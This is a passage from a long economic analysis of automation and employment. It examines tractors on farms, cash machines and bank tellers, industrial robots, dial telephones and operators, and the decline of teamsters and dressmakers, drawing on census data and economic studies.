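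Iowa's figures are also evidence against wages as the main cause of the spread of tractors before 1940. The share of its farms with a tractor rose from 29 to 55 per cent during the 1930s, when farm labour was cheap. Higher wages explain the 1940s much better. The number of horses and mules fell by almost half in that decade, and tractors spread quickly even in counties that grew little wheat or corn. Gross thinks wartime labour shortages probably helped tractors spread in those counties, as the farm population fell by about a fifth during the war. Together, the three studies suggest that the range of tasks tractors could do determined where they could spread before 1940, and that expensive labour then sped up the replacement of the remaining horses.

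Low wages may also help explain why horse breeding recovered in the 1930s, because they reduced the cost of the extra hours of work that horses required.

The accounts conflict most directly over the price of horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors made the horses they competed with cheaper. As northern farms and cities gave up horses, prices fell everywhere, and Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, when barely 1 per cent of farms there had a tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri tested the idea by holding horse prices at their 1910 level, and found hardly any effect on the number of tractors, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using it.

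That test holds only the horse's price fixed, so it covers only half of the argument. Feed was the main expense of keeping a horse, and Olmstead and Rhode say that tractors also lowered feed prices, by raising farm output and so depressing crop prices. The frictionless model also predicts a much steeper fall in horse numbers after 1940 than actually occurred, which is what one would expect if farmers let old animals live out their lives. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

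### Hours and workers saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm labour a year compared with horses. For the years up to 1944, they used the Department of Agriculture's estimate, which compares 1944 with 1917–21.

No such estimate exists for later years, so Olmstead and Rhode built one. At 1944's hours per acre, growing and harvesting the main field crops of 1959 would have taken farmers 3.67 billion more hours than it did, 1.55 billion of them before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. Olmstead and Rhode credited the tractor with three-quarters of the saving before the harvest and none of the saving at harvest, when combines and corn pickers also did much of the work. They then added the time farmers no longer spent looking after horses and subtracted about 100 million extra hours spent maintaining tractors and their equipment.

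| Saving | Billion hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, up to 1944 | 0.94 |
| Care of animals, up to 1944 | 0.76 |
| Field work before harvest, 1944–59 | 1.16 |
| Care of animals less tractor maintenance, 1944–59 | 0.58 |
| Total | 3.44 |

At 2,000 hours per person a year, the total equals the work of 1.72 million people. That is 24 per cent of farm employment in 1960 and 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment from 1910 to 1960.

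The estimate is deliberately low. Farm workers typically averaged between 1,640 and 1,790 hours a year, and at 1,700 hours the same saving would equal about 2 million workers, or 32 per cent of the fall. Attributing all of the later saving in pre-harvest work and a quarter of the saving in harvest work to the tractor instead raises the total to 4.35 billion hours. The estimate also leaves out about 1.1 billion hours a year that farmers had saved by 1944 because they needed to grow less feed.

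*Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) gives a far larger estimate. It calculates that without tractors or the machines that depended on them, American farms would have needed 14.4 million people in 1954, when they actually used the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers. The calculation counts combines and mechanical pickers as part of the tractor's effect and includes the extra land needed to feed the horses.

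They also assumed that farms without tractors would have used as much labour per acre in 1954 as in 1909. This credits the tractor with nearly all the farm labour saved over those 45 years, including savings from cars and lorries, which the Department of Agriculture estimated had reached 1.5 billion hours a year by 1944. The difference of 8.4 million workers is better treated as an upper limit on the labour saved by all farm mechanisation, and Olmstead and Rhode's figure is the safer estimate for the tractor alone.

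Half of the estimated savings in labor hours came after 1944, about twenty years after tractors began to account for most of the new power that farmers bought. Slow capital turnover was part of the reason for the delay. Almost two-fifths of the hours saved had been spent caring for animals, and a farmer who bought a tractor but kept the horses still had to feed them every day.

Nobody knows how many of the 1.72 million were people forced out of work. The number of workers per farm stayed close to two from 1910 to 1960, so farm employment fell mainly because there were fewer farms. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. Many buyers used their tractors to take on more land. In one early study of North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of buyers did so, adding 139 acres on average. A family could therefore lose its living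 because a neighbour had bought a tractor. Others left for better-paid work in the cities, and their departure helped raise the wages that made tractors worth buying.

Planters in the cotton South had a reason to keep their workers even where a tractor could do the ploughing, because they needed many people to pick the crop. In most southern states they secured this labour with year-long tenancy or sharecropping contracts. Gross, drawing on work by the economic historian Warren Whatley, explains that a planter who mechanised only the ploughing would still have needed the same families at harvest. In Texas and Oklahoma, where migrant workers picked much of the cotton, farmers bought tractors in large numbers before a practical cotton picker existed. Elsewhere in the South, fewer than 5 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1940.

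## Tasks and whole occupations, tested on cash machines and industrial robots

Southern planters kept their workers because a tractor could plough a cotton field but not pick the crop. Most occupations also combine several tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Automating a task means a machine does it or cuts the time a person needs for it. An occupation ends only when automation leaves so little work for people that employers stop hiring anyone to do it.

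Automation has seldom eliminated whole occupations. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, but only elevator operators mainly because of automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because demand for them fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Bessen also looked at a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, fully automatable with the technology of the time. All 37 still existed three years later.

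Three years is a short test, and an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing, as happened to telephone operators after their main task vanished. Bessen's count is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs automation removed. But it does support the narrower conclusion, which Freund and Mann also draw from the historical record, that the tasks within a job change long before the job disappears.

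### When employment grows although each unit needs less labour

Suppose a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a fraction s, while output grows by a fraction q. Employment is then (1 − s)(1 + q) times its old level, so it rises only if

q > s/(1 − s)

If a machine halves the labour per unit, output has to more than double for employment to grow. Bar-code scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, so shops had to sell about 23 per cent more goods to keep their cashiers as busy as before. Bessen reports that the number of cashiers has grown since scanners spread in the 1980s. Power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, so output had to rise fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers. It rose by more than that, because cloth became much cheaper and people bought much more of it.

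Lower prices alone often will not raise sales enough to save the jobs. Economists measure buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If labour makes up 40 per cent of a product's cost, and a machine that costs almost nothing halves the labour needed, the product becomes 20 per cent cheaper. Sales would then have to double to save the jobs, which requires an elasticity of about 3.1. The required elasticity is lower when labour is a larger share of the cost. If labour were the whole cost, the price would halve and an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

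Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a larger population or a change in the law. That growth keeps people in work just as well, but it does not reduce displacement.

Jobs can also move to another occupation. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so the number of designers grew while the number of typesetters fell. Bessen found the same pattern across American occupations since 1980. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster than without computers, but it grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more. The net gain was about 0.45 per cent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing.

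### Cash machines and bank tellers

The cash machine is the best-known example of a machine that took over tasks without reducing jobs. Barclays unveiled the first one at its branch in Enfield, London, on 27 June 1967 (Barclays, *From the archives the ATM is 50*, 2017). A Swedish machine began working in Uppsala two days later, according to *The ATM at 50* (Batiz-Lazo, 2017).

Early cash machines sometimes failed to return cards or paid out the wrong amount, and few people used them. In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) dates their American breakthrough to 1977, when Citibank spent $50 million installing them across its branches. At one branch in Queens, most customers still preferred to queue for a teller. But a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, and the machines worked all night.

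The table's figures for machines and branches come from the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007*. The count of tellers reported by employers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, its later editions for May of 2004, 2007, 2011, 2020 and 2023, and, for 2025, the bureau's *Tellers*. The teller count in the last column, from FRED's *Employed full time*, is lower because it comes from a survey of households and covers only full-time employees.

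| Year | Cash machines | Bank branches | Tellers, employers' count | Full-time tellers, household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19,000 | 39,000 | – | – |
| 1990 | 80,000 | 51,000 | – | – |
| 2000 | 273,000 | 65,000 | – | 274,000 |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 67,000 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 383,000 | 71,000 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 415,000 | 79,000 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | – | – | 544,150 | 283,000 |
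| 2020 | – | – | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | – | – | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | – | – | 339,200 | 183,000 |

By 2009 the United States had 425,010 cash machines, according to FRED's *Geographical Outreach*. If that was close to the final number, growth from 10% to 90% of it took about 22 years. It took longer if the total later passed 500,000, the figure in Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*.

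Teller employment grew as cash machines spread. Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) made the case famous by explaining this growth. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

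Bessen's figures fall slightly short of explaining growth in teller employment. The number of tellers per branch fell by 35 per cent, so the number of branches had to rise by 54 per cent to keep the same number of tellers. Bessen's figure for branches is a rise of 43 per cent, which would leave 7 per cent fewer tellers. The Federal Reserve's count of all branches rose by 51 per cent over the same years, which would leave about 2 per cent fewer. Because the figures are rounded, it is still fair to say that employment "held steady" over the period.

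Bessen's figures for tellers per branch also look too high. In 2004 the employers' count had 552,860 tellers for 71,000 branches, or fewer than eight per branch, even including some who worked for credit unions. Rural branches are smaller, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The proportional fall may still be about right.

### Would banks have opened the branches anyway?

Banks may have opened branches for reasons largely unrelated to cash machines. American law had long restricted where a bank could open branches, but states and then Congress relaxed those rules from the 1970s to the 1990s. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan describe nearly half a century of branch growth before 2010, which means the growth began before the first cash machine. They say deregulation made the expansion possible.

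The Federal Reserve's figures also suggest that cash machines were not the main reason for opening branches. The number of branches grew by about 2.7 per cent a year in the 1980s, 2.4 per cent in the 1990s and 2.8 per cent from 2000 to 2007. Growth hardly changed after the mid-1990s, when banks began installing machines much faster.

Cost savings also seem too small to explain so many new branches. If tellers' pay was a third of a branch's costs, which is a guess, then cutting tellers by 35 per cent reduced the branch's costs by about 12 per cent, before paying for the machines. Banks' demand for branches would need an elasticity of nearly 3 for that saving to produce 43 per cent more branches.

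The share of tellers displaced by cash machines depends on why banks opened new branches. On Bessen's figures, for every 100 tellers in 1988 there were 93 in 2004. If banks would have opened no extra branches without the machines, there would still have been 100 tellers, and the machines displaced 7 per cent of them. If banks would have opened all the new branches anyway, with 20 tellers in each, there would have been 143, and the machines displaced 35 per cent. Both calculations assume that cash machines caused the whole fall in tellers per branch, although some of it may reflect smaller new branches. The true figure is probably closer to 35 per cent than the usual account suggests, because so much of the branch growth had other causes. Even so, few tellers need have lost their jobs, since total teller employment fell only slightly.

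### Why teller jobs fell after 2007

Between 2007 and 2025 the employers' count of tellers fell by 44 per cent, a loss of nearly 270,000 jobs. The common lesson was already out of date when it became popular. In 2016 Bessen wrote that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, but in the household survey the number of full-time tellers fell by 23 per cent between 2007 and 2015.

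Oks blames the smartphone, arguing that mobile banking removed most customers' reasons to visit a branch, whereas the cash machine took over some of a branch's work. Branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, mostly in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks rules out a delayed effect of cash machines because they had stopped spreading long before the decline.

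Better evidence on which branches closed comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who found that in recent years banks closed about 5 per cent of branches a year where depositors were quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, but less than 2 per cent where they were slowest. Quick movers tend to be younger and better educated and to use mobile banking. Phone location data also show that branch visits fell more steeply during the pandemic in areas with financially sophisticated residents. These findings fit Oks's explanation but don't test it cleanly, because customers who chase interest rates make a branch less profitable whether or not they use mobile banking.

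Branch closures cannot explain the early part of the fall. According to Brookings, the country had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. Yet an average of 228,000 people worked full time as tellers from 2016 to 2018, a third fewer than in 2007. Banks were therefore cutting tellers at branches that stayed open. Mobile deposits could have caused this by reducing visits to the counter, but so could newer cash machines that accept cheques and do more of a teller's work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects such machines, along with video kiosks, to keep reducing the number of tellers per branch.

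Closures became more important later. Narayanan and colleagues put the total fall at roughly 20,000 branches by 2023, from a peak of more than 90,000, with over 4,000 closures in 2020 alone. (Their count starts from a higher level than the Federal Reserve's, probably because it includes more kinds of bank.)

Mergers are a weaker explanation for the turn from growth to decline. The number of American banks had been falling for decades while the number of branches rose, even though merged banks do close neighbouring branches. The financial crisis probably accounts for some of the 64,000 jobs lost between 2007 and 2011, when most customers did not yet bank by phone. Deregulation mainly explains the earlier growth, though it may have left some towns with more branches than they needed.

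Mobile banking is still the most likely main cause of the whole decline. Nobody has measured how many of the lost jobs are due to mobile banking and how many to improved cash machines, and the two effects might be hard to separate even with good data, because banks introduced both at about the same time. Teller employment held up for about forty years after the first cash machine worked, then fell by almost half in less than twenty, a pattern that is awkward for forecasters.

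The fall may have paused. The employers' count hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and the number of full-time tellers rose slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13 per cent decline by 2035, to 294,500, a loss of about 4,500 jobs a year. It also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupation, so banks could in principle make the whole reduction by attrition.

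### How far industrial robots have spread

General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a machine. According to MIT Sloan, the number of robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, but 46 years after the Unimate started work, there was still only about one robot for every thousand workers.

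Factories worldwide had 5 million robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States. The total number grew by only about 410,000, so by the federation's reckoning nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

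Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 factory employees. In 2024 it was 267 in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Even in Western Europe, factories had fewer than three robots for every hundred employees.

The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey found that about 2 per cent of American firms used robots from 2016 to 2018, but those firms employed roughly 16 per cent of workers. Large manufacturers can spread the cost of engineering and installation over long production runs, while a small workshop that makes a different part each week can't. Robots therefore look rarer in a count of firms than in a count of workers, and neither count measures how heavily firms use them.

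### What one more robot does to local employment

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how robots affected American jobs. They circulated the estimate in 2017 and published a revised version in 2020. They compared commuting zones (groups of counties where most people both live and work) that had many workers in industries adopting robots quickly, such as car manufacturing, with zones that had hardly any.

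Simply comparing zones that bought more robots with zones that bought fewer would be misleading. A booming factory might buy robots and hire people at the same time, or a struggling one might buy robots to survive. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured how fast each industry adopted robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. They assumed that this reflected progress in robotics and not conditions in, say, Michigan. A zone's exposure is

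exposure = Σᵢ (share of local workers in industry i) × (robots added per thousand workers in industry i)

where the second term leaves out robots that merely kept pace with the industry's growth. If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars, car manufacturers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, the zone's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. To predict which zones would adopt robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used employment shares from 1970, before most of the robots arrived.

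The published version of *Robots and Jobs* (2020) finds that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the employment result as 3.3 workers replaced per robot nationally. The two figures agree if about 60 per cent of the population has a job, because there are then about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, and 0.2 per cent of 1,670 is 3.3.

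Each robot therefore eliminated several jobs, but the United States had few robots. An increase of about one robot per thousand workers works out to a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs in a working-age population of around 200 million. Bessen puts the net loss of American manufacturing jobs over three decades at 5 million, so robots were probably a minor cause.

Two findings support the estimate. Zones that later became exposed to robots were not following different trends from other zones before 1990. Exposure to robots is also only weakly related to imports from China, offshoring or other information technology, so the estimate is unlikely to reflect their effects instead.

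Conclusions about the whole country are much less secure than those about local areas. Comparing zones shows how exposed places did relative to others, but misses anything that affected all of them equally. If robots make cars cheaper, drivers everywhere gain and may spend the savings on something that employs people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo need a model of trade between zones to turn the local result into a national one. Their 2017 range was 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) reported a local loss of 5.6 workers per robot, which corresponds to the top of that range. The same summary notes their caution that net effects are hard to measure.

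Another difficulty is that car manufacturers own so many of the robots that anything else that hurt car-making towns in those years, such as competition from foreign brands, could look like an effect of robots. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reuses the design to study applications for disability benefits, and checks for this in several ways, such as by controlling for each zone's change in car employment between 2004 and 2016. It finds no systematic link between its measure of robot exposure and zones' earlier characteristics, which is reassuring. But it warns that when one industry dominates, the usual calculation can misstate the margin of error, because two distant towns that both make cars don't provide independent evidence.

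### Why studies in Europe found smaller losses

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more favourable result in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Their result may differ from Acemoglu and Restrepo's partly because comparing local areas captures the effects of factory job cuts on nearby shops and restaurants, which comparing industries misses.

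In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues compared German areas with different exposure to robots from 1994 to 2014, when Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. Manufacturing lost jobs in the most exposed areas, but gains in business services offset those losses, so total local employment did not fall. German factories also exported much of what they made, so growing foreign demand may have helped sustain employment.

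Dauth and his co-authors followed individual workers and found that robots did not make people already working in manufacturing more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with their employer, and many moved to a different occupation in the same workplace. The lost manufacturing jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken when they started work. The displacement happened entirely through attrition, so a study that counted only dismissals would have missed it.

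### Firms that adopt and firms that do not

Firms that buy robots usually hire more people afterwards. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 in *Robots and Firms* (2021). Within four years of adopting robots, firms raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent and their employment by about 10 per cent on average, while firms that did not adopt robots lost jobs.

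Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found much the same in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. The adopters grew, partly by taking customers from competitors whose costs had not fallen. Overall industry employment, counting both adopters and competitors, fell.

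A hypothetical industry shows how both can be true. Firms that adopt robots employ 2,000 of its 10,000 workers and increase their staff by 10 per cent, adding 200 jobs. The other firms lose customers and cut their staff by 5 per cent, removing 400. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that employment grew 15 percentage points faster at the adopters, with 5 of those points coming from the other firms' cuts. The researcher might conclude that robots create jobs, although the industry has lost 200.

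Firms that were about to expand had more reason to buy robots, so some of the hiring at firms that adopted them would have happened anyway. The growth of these firms is therefore poor evidence of the effects of robots, even on those firms.

### What "few jobs lost" can mean

Total job losses from robots in the United States were small up to 2007, largely because there were so few robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot replaced more than three workers, so the small total is not evidence that robots don't displace workers. If factories had installed robots ten times as fast, the losses would presumably have been much larger, though probably not ten times as large, since the first robots went to the jobs that suited them best.

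Bank tellers kept their jobs because the number of branches grew, even as cash machines spread widely and cut the labour needed in each branch. This protected tellers only as long as customers wanted branches. Anyone who had attributed the steady employment of the 1990s to the cash machine itself would have failed to predict the fall after 2007, when customers found another way to bank.

As robots spread in France and Spain, the firms adopting them were hiring, and the job losses fell on other firms. In Germany, the losses fell on young people who never got a factory job. Neither loss appears in the payroll of a firm that has just bought a robot, where a reporter or an economist would naturally look first.

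## Shrinking occupations and displaced people, tested on telephone operators and teamsters

German factories that installed robots could cut jobs without dismissing many people because they hired fewer young workers. An occupation can shrink this way only as fast as its members leave. If 5 per cent leave each year and employers replace none of them, employment takes between 13 and 14 years to halve. If the work disappears faster than workers leave, employers have to dismiss people or find them other work.

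A national average can hide how fast work disappears in one place. Suppose that each year one town in fifty gets a machine that replaces everyone in some occupation. Nationally, the occupation loses 2 per cent of its original jobs a year, which retirements and departures could easily cover. But in each town that gets the machine, all the workers in that occupation lose their jobs at once, and vacancies elsewhere help only those who can move.

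Telephone operators are the best-documented case of an occupation that shrank slowly nationwide through sudden local declines. In 1920, about one in fifty working American women was an operator.

### Why AT&T took ninety years

At a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Mechanical switching, which dates from 1889, let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

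*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records to explain why AT&T took thirty years to start automating and almost sixty more to finish. The company had capital, enormous scale and its own equipment factory. Regulators limited its return on capital, but if anything this encouraged it to buy equipment, because it could use the investment to justify higher rates.

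One obstacle was that AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing, accounting and customer service around manual switching, so it could not replace the switchboard without changing them too. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that preparing a single exchange typically took two to three years. The local company had to get regulators' approval, install the machinery, hand out dial telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories.

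The early equipment was also not good enough. AT&T began experimenting with it in 1902 and found that it compared poorly with operators on cost and performance. Only a handful of independent telephone companies adopted it in its first 25 years. Most independents were presumably smaller than AT&T and had less to reorganise, so the difficulty of reorganising probably does not fully explain the slow adoption.

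The second delay, after 1919, had more to do with the size of towns. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000. In a big city, calls also had to pass through several operators, so the labour needed for each call rose as the network grew. Dial equipment stopped that rise, but it saved much less labour in a small town, where a few operators could handle every call.

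AT&T's engineers therefore recommended dial in 1917 only for large cities with several exchanges. Dial reached smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. Of the city characteristics Feigenbaum and Gross tested, population best explains which cities had switched by 1940. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed the work, but too briefly to explain most of the delay.

Dial served 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. On a logistic curve that ends at 100 per cent, those figures imply that dial would take about 38 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. A warning at congressional hearings around 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years" was wrong by more than three decades.

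### National numbers and local losses

The table uses Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts. "Young women" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group telephone companies mostly hired from.

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at private switchboards | Young women's share of telephone-company operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
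| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

Telephone companies employed 35 per cent more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even though nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dial service by then. The number fell by 16 per cent in the 1930s, but by only about 5 per cent if operators of private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and large firms are included.

In 1940, 60 per cent of telephones had dial service. If dial removed 50 to 80 per cent of operators wherever companies installed it, companies employed 30 to 48 per cent fewer operators that year than they would have needed without it. The lower end is more likely, because the 50 to 80 per cent range comes from data on young women, and older operators kept more of their jobs. The number of young women at telephone companies fell by about 61 per cent in the 1930s, while the number of other operators rose by almost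 half. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed operators, and companies preferred experienced staff for them.

In any one city, the change took minutes, as engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machinery. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Local managers decided when to switch, sometimes for reasons specific to one city, and this gave Feigenbaum and Gross something close to an experiment.

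Feigenbaum and Gross dated cities' switches to dial service from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross compared each of these cities, before and after its switch, with cities of similar size that still had operators over the same years. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover.

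### What happened to the operators

In principle, telephone companies could have managed most of this by attrition. Operator turnover was up to 40 per cent a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. At that rate, 22 per cent of the original operators would remain after three years of preparation, and the company could have filled the gaps with temporary workers.

But turnover was very uneven. In cities that kept manual switching, about a quarter of operators remained after ten years. If every operator had been equally likely to leave, fewer than one in a hundred would have. Many women left within a year or two, while others made a career of the job, and these career operators had the most to lose from automation.

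Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, which is hard because most women changed their surname at marriage. They used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had linked people to their census records. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. These were fewer than one in five of the operators they looked for, so they weighted the sample to resemble the full group. They also compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

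Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third, less likely to be telephone-company operators at the next census. For women over 25, the figure was 12 to 14 points. These older women were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain.

Among former operators who had a job ten years later, women from cities that switched were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 per cent less on average. These figures use women's typical pay in each occupation in 1940, so they leave out any pay cut within an occupation.

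A census every ten years also misses people who were out of work for a few months or a year. A government survey published in 1933 partly fills this gap by following up 78 displaced operators after a year. It found 18 back at the telephone company, 33 working in other industries, and 27 doing neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and later earned less.

### The women who would have been operators

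Young women who reached working age after their city switched seem to have found other jobs. The share of all young women who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points.

However, the 95 per cent margin of error for that second estimate extends to a fall of about 0.8 points, so it does not rule out that other employers replaced none of the lost jobs. The changes in particular occupations make that unlikely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points after a switch, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses by 0.8. The average young woman's occupation paid about 1 per cent less than it would have without the switch.

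Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers whom telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had reduced demand. Young women also benefited because office work was expanding across the country and dial equipment could not do typists' work. If one machine had replaced operators and typists at the same time, they would have had fewer other jobs to take.

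### Why people avoid a job before the machine arrives

Telephone operators seldom had reason to think about automation when they took the job, since most expected to leave soon. Someone choosing a trade for life does. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, model this choice for a career with two halves. Let w be the wage while the old technology lasts, v the lower wage once the machine arrives, and λ the chance that it arrives before the second half. A young person who needs a wage of θ to prefer this job to the alternatives will enter if

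w + δ[(1 − λ)w + λv] > (1 + δ)θ

where δ is the weight the person gives to later pay compared with pay now.

Suppose θ is $20 an hour, λ is one in four, v is $12 and later pay counts as much as present pay. The person would enter at any wage above $20 if there were no prospect of a machine, but that prospect raises the threshold to about $21.14. Fewer young people enter at the old wage, so employers run short of staff and have to pay more. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra pay an obsolescence rent.

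Only the first half of the calculation applies to older workers, who still need just $20, so a job at $21.14 has become more attractive to them. The model therefore predicts that employment falls, wages rise and the workforce ages while the machine is expected but has not yet arrived. Once it arrives, wages drop below their original level. An occupation can also age because employers stop hiring, but that would not explain older people entering it more often.

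### Teamsters and dressmakers

Teamsters drove the horse-drawn wagons that delivered goods around American cities. The first commercial motor truck went on sale in the 1890s, but until the First World War it was unclear when trucks would be good and cheap enough to replace horses. Cavounidis and colleagues treat 1910 to 1919 as the period when trucks threatened the occupation, and date the truck's arrival to about 1919, when large numbers of military trucks entered the civilian market.

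*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, applies the same idea to dressmakers and milliners (hat-makers), whose customers switched to ready-made clothes.

| Year | Registered motor trucks | Teamsters | Dressmakers and milliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | – | 408,000 | 409,000 |
| 1910 | 10,000 | 422,000 | 435,000 |
| 1920 | Over 1 million | 351,000 | 235,000 |
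| 1930 | About 3.5 million | 178,000 | 149,000 |

The number of teamsters fell by 17 per cent in the 1910s and by half in the 1920s. The census office's own count, which defines the occupation differently, fell by only 5 per cent in the 1910s and by 73 per cent in the 1920s. By either count, the early decline may not have been entirely due to anticipation. The country already had about 250,000 trucks by 1916, more than one for every two teamsters, and some of them must have replaced horses.

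The men's ages are better evidence. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about a third less likely to become teamsters over the next decade than men who had been 20 in 1900. The oldest men became more likely than before to enter the occupation and to stay in it. General labourers, who often moved in and out of teamster work, showed no comparable pattern.

The wage evidence is weaker. By 1919 teamsters' pay had risen 8.1 per cent from its 1913 to 1916 level, relative to similar trades, and it then fell 19.8 per cent in a single year. These are union rates in five cities, and the rise is only marginally significant. It also began in 1917, when the United States entered the war, although the threat supposedly began in 1910. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that railway freight was flat in these years, so demand for hauling probably did not cause the rise. But teamsters worked mostly within cities, and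 railway tonnage is a rough guide to local deliveries.

Some teamsters, mainly younger ones, became truck drivers. Of the teamsters who moved to other work in the 1920s, 13 per cent of those aged 26 to 35 by 1930 had become truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. A quarter of the older group had become labourers.

The dressmaking workforce grew older before it shrank. Between 1900 and 1910 the number of dressmakers and milliners grew by 6 per cent, yet the share of employed 25-year-old women who did this work fell from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent. Among employed women over 55, the share fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 per cent. In the following decade the occupation lost 46 per cent of its workers. Young women may have foreseen the decline, or they may just have preferred the office and telephone jobs that were opening up. Cavounidis and colleagues have no consistent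 wage data to help distinguish between these explanations.

### Truck drivers and the threat of driverless trucks

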